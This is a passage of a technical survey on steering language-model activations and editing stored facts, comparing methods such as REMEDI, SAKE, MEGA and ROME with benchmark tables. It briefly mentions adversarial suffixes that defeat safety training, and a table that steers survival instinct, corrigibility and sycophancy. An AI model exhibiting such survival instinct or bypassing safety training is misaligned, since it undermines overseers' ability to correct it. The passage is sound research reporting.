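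They call the first principal component a reading vector. PCA doesn't determine which way along the line means more of the concept, so they use labelled examples to set the sign. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. For the two pairs in the example above, this method gives the direction $(-0.38, 0.92)$. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is almost the same, at $(-0.45, 0.89)$.

The name comes from the vector's other use, measuring how strongly a concept is present in an activation by taking the dot product of the two. Zou and colleagues describe three operations for control. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one to the Eiffel Tower prompt, with $h = (4, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 2)$.

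| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear combination | $h' = h \pm v$ | $(3, 3)$ when adding $v$ |
| Piece-wise | $h' = h + \text{sign}(h^T v)\,v$ | $(5, -1)$ |
| Projection | $h' = h - \dfrac{h^T v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$ | $(3.6, 1.8)$ |

Only the linear combination suits this edit, because it moves the activation towards Rome whatever it was before. The piece-wise operation strengthens the existing tendency, which here is towards Paris, so it makes "Paris" even more likely. Projection removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$, which narrows the gap between the two cities but leaves "Paris" more likely.

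The piece-wise operation is useful when the model already makes the right distinction but its behaviour should reflect that distinction more strongly. Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on Llama, refuse harmful instructions. Without steering, the model refused 16% of harmful instructions that came with a suffix designed to defeat its safety training. The linear combination raised this to 81% and the piece-wise operation to 83%. On harmless instructions without such a suffix, the share the model followed fell from 94% to 86% with the linear combination and to 88% with the piece-wise operation.

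A reading vector is the same for every input, which Zou and colleagues consider a drawback. As an alternative, they compute a contrast vector by running the current input with two opposing instructions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They found this considerably stronger, but it requires extra computation for every input. When they steer several layers with contrast vectors, a change in one layer alters the activations in the next, so they start at the earliest layer and calculate each new vector after applying the previous one.

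### Moving the Eiffel Tower by steering

Zou and colleagues also used a reading vector to edit a fact in Llama-2-Chat-13B, the location of the Eiffel Tower. They first had the model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, then made a second version of each by replacing "Paris" with "Rome". They put every sentence into a template, where it was the model's response to an instruction to write a statement about the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in "Paris, France" or "Rome, Italy". They extracted the reading vector from the differences between the two versions and added it to the model's activations with a positive coefficient.

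The steered model placed the tower in Rome. In a second example with a different form of question, it correctly inferred that the tower and the Louvre were in different places, since the Louvre was still in Paris. Zou and colleagues present this as evidence of both generalisation and specificity.

The evidence is one figure with no benchmark score, so it shows that steering can change this fact but not how often it would work for others. One correct answer about the Louvre is also weak evidence that the edit affects only the Eiffel Tower. In the two-number example, the vector pushed everything from Paris towards Rome, yet the Louvre stayed in Paris at a strength of 1.2 because the model's confidence in that answer had been higher. The real vector may have a similar defect, because both versions of each sentence were about the Eiffel Tower. The subtraction therefore probably removed much of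 what was specific to the tower and left a direction for "Rome instead of Paris". Ten questions about other sights in Paris, as in CounterFact, would have been a much better test.

### Why a fixed push suits a trait better than a fact

The problem is easiest to see at the model's final step. Let $w_R$ and $w_P$ be the rows for "Rome" and "Paris" in the matrix that gives each token its score. If researchers add $a\,v$ just before this step, the new probabilities $P'$ satisfy

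$$\log\frac{P'(\text{Rome})}{P'(\text{Paris})} = \log\frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P(\text{Paris})} + a\,(w_R - w_P)^T v$$

The last term does not contain $h$, so it is the same for every prompt. A constant term suits a trait such as cheerfulness, but an edit to a fact should not affect most prompts. Among the prompts it should change, those that start with a larger lead for "Paris" need a stronger push.

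Scialanga and colleagues measured the second problem separately from the first. Their method, SAKE, uses a scope detector to decide which inputs to steer. Their baseline kept the detector but added only a constant shift, the difference between two average activations in the last layer. The average for the old fact was taken over about 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt. For the new fact, they put an instruction before each paraphrase to avoid the old object and repeat the sentence with the new one.

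They also tested a version of Activation Addition that used the same detector and one pair of prompts per edit. The table gives the percentage of successful edits over the first 2,000 records of CounterFact, with each method making one edit at a time.

| Method | Model | Edit prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of prompts | GPT-2 XL | 85.00 | 29.78 |
| Constant shift between averages | GPT-2 XL | 85.05 | 35.45 |
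| One pair of prompts | Llama 2 7B | 90.10 | 33.65 |
| Constant shift between averages | Llama 2 7B | 91.05 | 40.73 |

Using many prompts barely improved results on the edit prompt and added six or seven points on paraphrases, more than half of which still failed. The detector can't be the main cause, because SAKE's full method, which replaces the constant shift with a learned transformation, succeeded on more than 80% of paraphrases with the same detector. More likely, the average shift was too weak for many individual wordings.

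The constant shift did better on some of the RippleEdits tests, for which Scialanga and colleagues also included prompts about the consequences of each edit. On subject aliasing and both compositionality tests, it came within about two points of their full method with GPT-2 XL but was 3 to 24 points behind with Llama 2 7B. A constant vector can therefore be of some use for editing facts, but how well it works depends heavily on the model and the test.

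Steering also works better for traits than for knowledge in tasks other than fact editing. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 from describing the trait in the prompt. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, which require biographical knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. They conclude that steering can shift a disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge that the context has not already activated.

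That conclusion fits the results for CounterFact, but the ranking of categories is less certain than it looks from the averages. Bas and Novak report that in their separate tests of different steering strengths, personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates, the reverse of the order in their main comparison. Public figures did worst in both. Bas and Novak also steered only layer 15, so another layer might work better for knowledge.

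### Choosing the strength

The effect of a given $a$ depends on the length of $v$, so $a$ alone is a poor measure of steering strength. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, instead uses the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation, $\lVert a v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. The researchers tried eight ratios from 0.05 to 0.5 in each of 28 layers. Steering was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but the text became less coherent as strength rose.

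Moderate steering strengths can have a large effect. Panickssery and colleagues tested each behaviour with 50 multiple-choice questions and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing that behaviour.

| Behaviour | $a = -1$ | No steering | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
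| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Steering at these strengths lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, according to the summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues limited the range because both GPT-4 and human readers judged free-form text to be worse at larger strengths.

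Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, measured the effect of steering across a range of strengths in eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to models with 8 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy, computing each mean from 500 texts. At each strength, the model wrote 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. As strength increased, the share of continuations with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

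To measure the damage, they calculated cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log P$ for the token that actually comes next, so it rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. In every model, it was lowest near $a = 0$, rose on both sides and eventually levelled off. For small strengths, their theory gives

$$\text{increase in cross-entropy} \approx c\,a^2, \qquad c \ge 0$$

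so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the damage. They derived this for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Such a model already has the lowest possible loss, so a small push in either direction can only raise it.

The plateau at very large strengths occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before calculating its final scores. If $a\,v$ is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, only the direction of $v$ remains after rescaling, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whether or not they fitted the sentence.

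As steering strength increased between these extremes, the probability of most concept-related tokens rose to a peak and then fell as a few others came to dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a sweet spot, where words related to the concept are more likely but the model still has a normal range of words to choose from. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every input.

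Bas and Novak got a different curve from Taimeskhanov and colleagues. As they raised the coefficient from 1 to 20, the trait score rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. The judge used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues counted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. Bas and Novak's judge rated how well the whole response showed the trait, so a string of joyful words would probably score low for a joyful personality.

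Researchers usually choose the strength by trial and error. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions per combination. It kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 75, then tested nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.

Steering fewer token positions is another way to limit the damage. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) proposes adding the vector at randomly chosen positions. In its tests on making Gemma 2 2B less toxic, repetition and perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is) both rose with the share of positions steered. The best strength tends to be higher when fewer positions receive the vector, which partly offsets the benefit.

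### The same vector on different inputs

A steering strength that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Braun and colleagues applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 with a strength of 1, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and attitudes. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the answer that showed the behaviour and the other answer, before and after steering. On average, the gap moved in the intended direction, but it moved the opposite way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

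Adding the same vector can have opposite effects on different prompts because the remaining layers combine it with everything else in the prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerable" for inputs that move the wrong way. It found that success often depended on something as trivial as which answer option stood for the behaviour. The researchers had balanced the options when they built the vectors, so an imbalance in the training questions can't explain this.

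Researchers can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference for each pair of answers with the final steering vector, and found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when these differences pointed in similar directions. In the two-number example, the two differences have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 with $v$, so both point in a similar direction to it. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, many differences were nearly perpendicular to the vector, and the average represented few of the individual pairs.

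The size of the difference is much less informative. Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation ($r = -0.045$) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. Braun and colleagues did find that separation helped, but they measured it relative to the spread within each group. The two findings are compatible because two averages can be far apart even if the groups overlap.

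Different vectors can also steer the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no format clearly performed better than the others. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the model's representation of a concept, much as a successful ROME edit is weak evidence that they have found where the model stored a fact.

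## How steering is restricted to one fact

A fixed steering vector can change facts other than the intended one, and it can also be too weak to change the intended fact for some wordings of the prompt. Researchers have therefore applied steering only to certain tokens or prompts, and some methods also adapt the steering to each prompt.

### Steering only at the subject's name

In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) steer only at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, REMEDI (representation mediation), converts a sentence stating the new fact into a vector for that fact.

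To move the Eiffel Tower, the model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", and REMEDI averages the activations over the words after the name. Call this average $h_{attr}$. When a later prompt mentions the tower, REMEDI takes the activation at the last token of its name, $h_{entity}$, and replaces it with

$$z = h_{entity} + W h_{attr} + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are extra parameters, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Every edit uses the same $W$ and $b$, so once they are trained, a new edit needs only one new sentence, whereas ROME has to search for a new value each time.

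Hernandez and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ on 5,000 CounterFact edits by minimising

$$-\log P_z(o^*) \;+\; \lambda_1 \log P_z(o) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place. The first term rewards the new object and the second penalises the old one. The third penalises any change in the model's predictions between the subject's name and the answer, which rules out the lazy solution of predicting "Rome" after every word.

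The method was tested on another 5,000 edits in GPT-J, with efficacy measured by the probability comparison. The last column, essence, measures how closely the model's continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is" resembles the one it wrote before the edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
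| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620.1 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 | 28.6 |

REMEDI's perfect specificity score is less impressive than it looks, because the user decides which tokens to change, so a question about another subject, such as the Louvre, goes through the unedited model. Putting the fact in the prompt also scores 100, presumably because the researchers added it only to prompts about the edited subject.

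Choosing which subject to edit also doesn't limit the edit to one relation. After an edit gave Wiener schnitzel a Japanese origin, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series. After another edit changed the broadcaster of the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS, the model placed the show in the 1970s. ROME's essence score is only slightly higher than REMEDI's, so this kind of damage isn't specific to REMEDI.

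REMEDI depends on having training examples in the same form as the edits. Efficacy fell only slightly, from 99.5% for new facts whose wording had appeared in the training set to 95.5% for the rest, but all of these facts came from CounterFact. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 could handle most of their examples from the prompt alone. In their own tests, REMEDI helped less when the model was already more accurate. When they gave GPT-J a sentence from someone's biography and asked for the person's occupation, REMEDI raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy rose only from 71% to 72%.

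### Fitting a map to many wordings

SAKE, by Scialanga and colleagues, represents a fact as a set of sentences and uses them to fit a map from old activations to new ones. It automatically checks each prompt to decide whether to apply the map.

A language model such as GPT-4 writes 100 paraphrases of the edit prompt, each ending just before the object, though an expert could write them instead. For the tests on implications, Scialanga and colleagues added prompts about the consequences of the edit, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes who the president is. They used 10 of these prompts per edit for GPT-2 XL, with four noisy copies of each activation, and about 50 per edit for Llama 2 7B.

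SAKE runs the model on every sentence and saves the last layer's activation at the last token as the source activation. It collects the target activations from the same sentences, but puts an instruction to use the new object before each one, so that the unedited model behaves roughly as the edited one should.

**Fitting the map.** SAKE fits a map of the form $m(h) = Ah + b$ that gives the source activations the same mean and covariance as the target activations. If $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the mean and covariance of the source, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ those of the target, then

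$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

This formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. It is the exact solution when both distributions are normal.

In one dimension, the formula for $A$ reduces to the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the source activations have mean 2 and variance 1, and the target activations have mean 5 and variance 4. Then $A = \sqrt{4/1} = 2$ and $b = 5 - 2 \times 2 = 1$, so an activation of 3 goes to

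$$m(3) = 2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$$

A constant shift adds the difference between the means and gives $3 + (5 - 2) = 6$. The activation started one standard deviation above the source mean. The map keeps it one standard deviation above the target mean, at 7, while the shift puts it only half a standard deviation above. The map and the shift agree at the source mean, and the gap between them grows with distance from it. Below the source mean, an activation of 1 goes to 3 under the map and 4 under the shift.

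In many dimensions, $A$ stretches or shrinks the activations along several perpendicular directions, each by its own factor. A vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so there are too few sentences to estimate all of these factors. The software therefore adds a small constant to every variance. In directions where neither set of activations varies, the two variances are then equal, so the map only shifts the activations by a constant.

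About half as many sentences would have been enough. On 150 CounterFact edits, using 50 paraphrases gave 92% accuracy on the edit prompt and 84% on paraphrases of that prompt.

### Deciding which prompts to steer

SAKE's scope detector uses a separate, smaller model that turns a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, such that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of a new prompt and $\bar{e}$ the average embedding of the generated sentences, SAKE applies the map when

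$$\lVert e(x) - \bar{e} \rVert < \epsilon$$

Otherwise the model runs unchanged. The threshold $\epsilon$ was 6.75 for CounterFact and between 5.3 and 5.5 for the Popular subset of RippleEdits.

A higher threshold catches more paraphrases but also more prompts that SAKE should leave alone. Suppose three prompts have these distances from the average (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | Distance | Should SAKE steer? |
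|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower can be found in | 4.0 | Yes |
| The Louvre is located in the city of | 6.2 | No |
| To climb Gustave Eiffel's famous tower, tourists travel to | 6.8 | Yes |

With a threshold of 5, the model still places the Louvre in Paris, but it also places the tower there in the third prompt. Raising the threshold to 7 changes the answer to "Rome" for both prompts about the tower, but also for the Louvre. No threshold gets all three right, because the Louvre prompt shares more of its wording with the edit than the third prompt does.

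Scialanga and colleagues found the same trade-off on the first 150 CounterFact edits, where raising $\epsilon$ improved paraphrase scores and lowered specificity. Those edits are also among the 2,000 in their main test, so if they used this experiment to pick the threshold, the final scores are slightly inflated. They expect a trained classifier to do better than a simple distance, but it would need retraining whenever someone added an edit.

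Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, train a detector that makes a separate decision at every token. Their method, ORE, adds a small network to a frozen model, and the gate in it learns to open at the edited subject's tokens and stay closed everywhere else, including throughout unrelated texts. The changed activation is

$$h' = h + g\,v(h), \qquad g \in \{0, 1\}$$

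where $g$ is the gate and $v(h)$ a change that the network computes from the current activation.

ORE is also meant to remove from each edit whatever it shares with other facts. It subtracts the activation for a sentence with the old object from the activation for one with the new object, much as one would to compute an ordinary steering vector. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along the main directions in which unrelated facts with the same sentence pattern vary. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the difference $\Delta$ becomes $\Delta - UU^T\Delta$, and training moves the activations towards this target.

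With 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, ORE scored 92.2% on paraphrases and 83.1% on specificity. MEMIT scored 69.6% and 88.3%, and AlphaEdit 92.9% and 67.3%. An earlier representation-tuning method that ORE builds on scored 40.3% on specificity, but the gate is not the only difference between the two. Yu and colleagues concede that their approach is inherently weaker than weight editing at protecting unrelated facts, because it only discourages changes elsewhere.

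A benchmark can reveal a bad detector only if it contains prompts that the detector should reject. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, examined 1,689 questions from three datasets, including CounterFact. Singh's editor keeps edits in a table outside the model. For each question, it could give the stored answer, reason from retrieved text, or ignore the edit. Choosing the best available option for each question with hindsight gave 78.74% accuracy, the same as a fixed rule that never ignored an edit.

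Every question asked for the edited answer, so none required ignoring an edit. After Singh deleted the relevant edit from the table for about half the questions, 52 of them did require it.

CounterFact's specificity prompts, which weren't among the 1,689 questions, are ones a detector should reject, so Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks can't measure the decision to apply an edit at all is too strong. But these prompts always ask about a different subject from the edited one. It may be much harder for a detector to distinguish two questions about the same subject, such as one about Prince's mother and one about his sibling. In Singh's editor, a check on the relation lowered the rate of wrongly applied edits from 97% to 67% but barely changed the overall score on RippleEdits.

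### SAKE's results

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with ROME and with the version of Activation Addition that uses one pair of prompts and SAKE's detector. The first three scores are from 2,000 CounterFact edits, and the scores on the two doubt tests, DI and DII, are from 150. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Specificity | DI | DII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
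| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 82.67 | 33.33 | 14.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, one pair of prompts | 85.00 | 29.78 | 82.75 | 82.00 | 80.67 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 84.52 | 98.67 | 98.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99.95 | 68.20 | 93.48 | 1.33 | 23.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, one pair of prompts | 90.10 | 33.65 | 81.45 | 82.67 | 98.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 97.70 | 82.03 | 85.59 | 92.00 | 98.67 |

SAKE scores 11 to 14 points higher than ROME on paraphrases and 2 to 3 points lower on the edit prompt. On Llama 2, ROME scores 8 points higher on specificity. MEMIT scored only 36.60% on paraphrases with GPT-2 XL, but its results aren't comparable because it was tested with all 2,000 edits in place at once, while the other methods made one edit at a time.

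The largest differences are in the doubt tests. A model with the new fact at the start of its prompt passed at most 4% of the time, so copying the new object from the prompt can't fully explain SAKE's scores.

A more likely explanation is that SAKE changes the last layer's activation, after the earlier layers have processed the objection, so the objection has no later layer to affect. Even a fixed vector from one pair of prompts passed at least 80% of the time. A high score therefore shows that steering can override the model's response to an objection, not that the model is defending the fact.

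The next table gives the percentages for the Popular subset of RippleEdits. CompMEMIT is a control that applies MEMIT to the edit prompt and 10 of the implication prompts generated for SAKE.

| Model and method | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 38.62 | 16.67 | 51.96 | 39.43 |
| GPT-2 XL, CompMEMIT | 20.69 | 0.00 | 10.10 | 14.71 |
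| GPT-2 XL, one pair of prompts | 26.63 | 29.17 | 42.12 | 50.68 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 50.00 | 33.33 | 54.59 | 58.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 27.51 | 8.28 | 47.72 | 29.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, CompMEMIT | 17.21 | 7.89 | 8.45 | 48.83 |
| Llama 2 7B, one pair of prompts | 9.57 | 18.12 | 47.69 | 59.40 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 44.32 | 27.63 | 53.34 | 56.93 |

SAKE scores higher than ROME throughout this table. However, it doesn't require the model to work out the consequences of the edit, because a person or another language model has already written prompts about them. The target activations come from runs in which the prompts included the right answers. A high score may mean only that the generated prompts resembled the test questions.

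### Moving the map to earlier layers

MEGA, by Cao and colleagues (2026), keeps SAKE's detector and type of map but steers a range of middle and late layers instead of only the last one. Their analysis of successful edits suggested that attention in these layers does the most to promote the new object. MEGA therefore steers the residual stream in each of these layers just after attention adds its output and before the MLP.

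For each edit, MEGA collects source and target activations as SAKE does. It reduces them to 512 dimensions with PCA, which made steering more stable, and fits the transport map in the reduced space. On CounterFact, it steers layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL and layers 13 to 31 of Llama 2 7B.

Steering a single early layer with MEGA had almost no effect. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy was below 3% at layer 20, 18% at layer 25 and 63% at layer 30. Yet REMEDI worked best at layer 1 of GPT-J. The two results are consistent if recall works as Geva and colleagues describe. REMEDI changes the subject's vector before attention extracts anything from it. MEGA takes its activations from the last token of the prompt, and even if an early layer there already encodes "Rome", later attention layers can still retrieve "Paris" from the unchanged vector at "Tower".

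Cao and colleagues compared MEGA with five other editing methods on 120 CounterFact edits, making each edit separately. In-context editing used 16 worked examples. The scores are proportions.

| Method | GPT-2 XL accuracy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
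| MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| In-context editing | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| SAKE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

MEGA has the best paraphrase score on both models. Cao and colleagues average the three scores in the table with those from the two doubt tests, which gives 0.96 for MEGA and 0.62 for ROME on GPT-2 XL. Most of that gap comes from the doubt tests, where MEGA scored 1.00 on both and ROME scored 0.36 and 0.07. Without them, the averages are 0.93 for MEGA and 0.89 for ROME. On Llama 2, MEGA's 0.93 is barely above MEMIT's 0.92.

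The comparison supports the choice of layers less strongly. On GPT-2 XL, steering layers 31 to 47 worked as well as steering layers 15 to 40, so the middle layers weren't necessary. MEGA's advantage over SAKE might come from steering several layers instead of one. Cao and colleagues also tested the layer ranges on the same 120 edits and reported the best configurations, which tends to overstate MEGA's lead.

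On 120 edits from the Popular subset, weight editing did better on the larger model.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity | Subject aliasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
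| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Steering kept a clear lead only on compositionality II. ROME's low score there is expected, because the questions leave out the name that ROME's key depends on.

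On Popular, SAKE's accuracy on the edit prompt itself is less than half, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 on CounterFact. One possible reason is that its sentences for Popular include implications with different right answers, and SAKE uses a single map for all of them.

SAKE's compositionality I score on Llama 2 is also far below the 44.32% that Scialanga and colleagues reported. They used about 50 implication prompts per edit on that model, while Cao and colleagues generated 10 and added noisy copies. On GPT-2 XL, where both groups used 10, the scores were 50% and 60%. The two groups tested different subsets, but the pattern suggests that SAKE's success on implications depends heavily on how many of them are supplied in advance.

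These averages are hard to trust in either direction. Some versions of MEGA steered only the output of the MLP layers and had almost no effect. One made 1.7% of the edits on GPT-2 XL but scored 1.00 on subject aliasing, while another made 6.7% and scored 0.00. An editor that rarely produces the new object shouldn't produce it under every alias, so the aliasing score must partly measure something other than the edit. ROME's lead on accuracy, 0.99 against 0.82, is the most reliable part of the reversal.

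### How fair the comparisons are

ROME received one statement of each new fact, while SAKE received 100 paraphrases, and the test also uses paraphrases. Gangadhar and Stratos had already shown that extra training examples can make fine-tuning a good editing method instead of a poor one, so some of steering's advantage probably comes from the extra paraphrases.

CompMEMIT, which received extra prompts, was meant to address this, but it did worse than ROME on every Popular score except relation specificity on Llama 2. Scialanga and colleagues take this as a sign that optimising several implications for one subject harms the model.

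The result probably says more about MEMIT's keys than about extra text. "Prince's sibling is" and "The profession of Prince's sibling is" need different answers, but MEMIT would store both under nearly the same key, the vector at the end of "Prince". If two edits need the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ under one key $k$, the matrix that minimises

$$\lVert W'k - v_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W'k - v_2 \rVert^2$$

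returns $W'k = (v_1 + v_2)/2$, which may not produce either answer. With eleven prompts the compromise is worse.

The control also used MEMIT, although the comparison was with ROME, and it supplied implications but no paraphrases, so it doesn't explain the CounterFact results. A better test would give ROME all 100 paraphrases and search for one value that works for every wording. This would be a small change, because ROME's search already averages over texts with different beginnings.

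The fine-tuning baseline was weak too. Cao and colleagues used the default settings of EasyEdit, a common software library, and trained one layer. On Llama 2, the trained model gave the new answer to the edit prompt only 45% of the time. Better versions of fine-tuning get nearly all their edits right on newer models of similar size, so this result doesn't represent fine-tuning in general. A fair baseline would train on the same sentences that SAKE and MEGA receive.

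ROME's paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL is 96.4% in the original tests by Meng and colleagues, 73.7% in the SAKE comparison and 80% in the MEGA comparison. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. Under the probability comparison, unedited GPT-2 XL already scores 24.7%, whereas the versions of MEGA that had no effect scored about 1%, so Cao and colleagues must have used a stricter rule. Singh, whose rule gives unedited GPT-J less than 1%, measured 75.7% for ROME on that model, compared with 99.1% in the original tests. Scores are therefore comparable only within each study, so MEGA's 93% and ROME's original 96.4% don't show that ROME is better.

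Specificity in these studies depends mostly on the detector. On GPT-2 XL, MEGA's specificity was exactly 0.871 with four different ranges of layers. On Llama 2, every version had a specificity of 0.888, including one that never produced the new object on the edit prompt. The simplest explanation is that the detector wrongly accepts 11% to 13% of nearby prompts, regardless of how the model is then steered. Scialanga and colleagues make a similar point about SAKE, so they left specificity out of their comparison with a constant shift.

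ROME had no detector, so the specificity columns compare a weight change that applies to every prompt with an activation change that is off for most prompts. The same distance test could also be used to apply ROME's weight change only to prompts about the Eiffel Tower, but neither study tried that combination.

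## When a steering vector and a weight edit are the same change

Adding one fixed vector to a layer's output at every token has exactly the same effect as changing some of that layer's weights. Steering and weight editing differ more in how they select which inputs to affect than in whether they change activations or weights, and many of their typical errors come from that selection.

### A steering vector as a bias

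In many models, an MLP layer also adds a fixed vector $b$, called a bias, to its output. The formula used so far left it out. With $W$ for $W_{proj}$ and $k$ for the vector that enters it, the layer's output is $Wk + b$. If $h$ is the residual stream just before the layer adds this output, steering just after it gives

$$h + (Wk + b) + a\,v = h + Wk + (b + a\,v)$$

The right-hand side is what an unsteered model computes with bias $b + a\,v$. A bias is a weight, so an engineer could save the model with the new bias and delete the steering code. Llama's MLP layers have no bias, but adding one is a small change to the architecture.

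*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to write three methods in the same form. In the table, $d_{in}$ and $d_{out}$ are the lengths of the layer's input and output vectors, and $r$ is the rank of the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$.

| Method | Change to the layer's output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | $\Delta W k + \Delta b$ | $d_{in}d_{out} + d_{out}$ |
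| LoRA | $BAk$ | $r(d_{in} + d_{out})$ |
| Steering vector | $\Delta b$ | $d_{out}$ |

For one such matrix in Llama 2 7B, this comes to about 45 million numbers for fine-tuning, 121,000 for LoRA at rank 8 and 4,096 for a steering vector.

Xu and colleagues also trained all three kinds of change on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, then multiplied each by a range of strengths. All three produced curves of much the same shape. Preference for the target concept rose in a straight line at small strengths and then flattened, while the model's ability to give a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. But these curves are averages over many prompts about concepts such as power-seeking, so two methods with the same curve can still differ on whether editing the Eiffel Tower's location also changes where the model places the Louvre.

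### Where the equality fails

A bias acts at every position in every text. Contrastive activation addition steers only after the user's prompt, and REMEDI steers only at the end of the subject's name, so no bias can reproduce either method. The difference matters because a bias also changes the model's representation of the prompt, which later tokens draw on through attention.

Steering that depends on the input can't be a bias, but it may still be a weight edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives the example of projection, which removes a direction $d$ of length 1 from the activations. Applied to one layer's output, it gives

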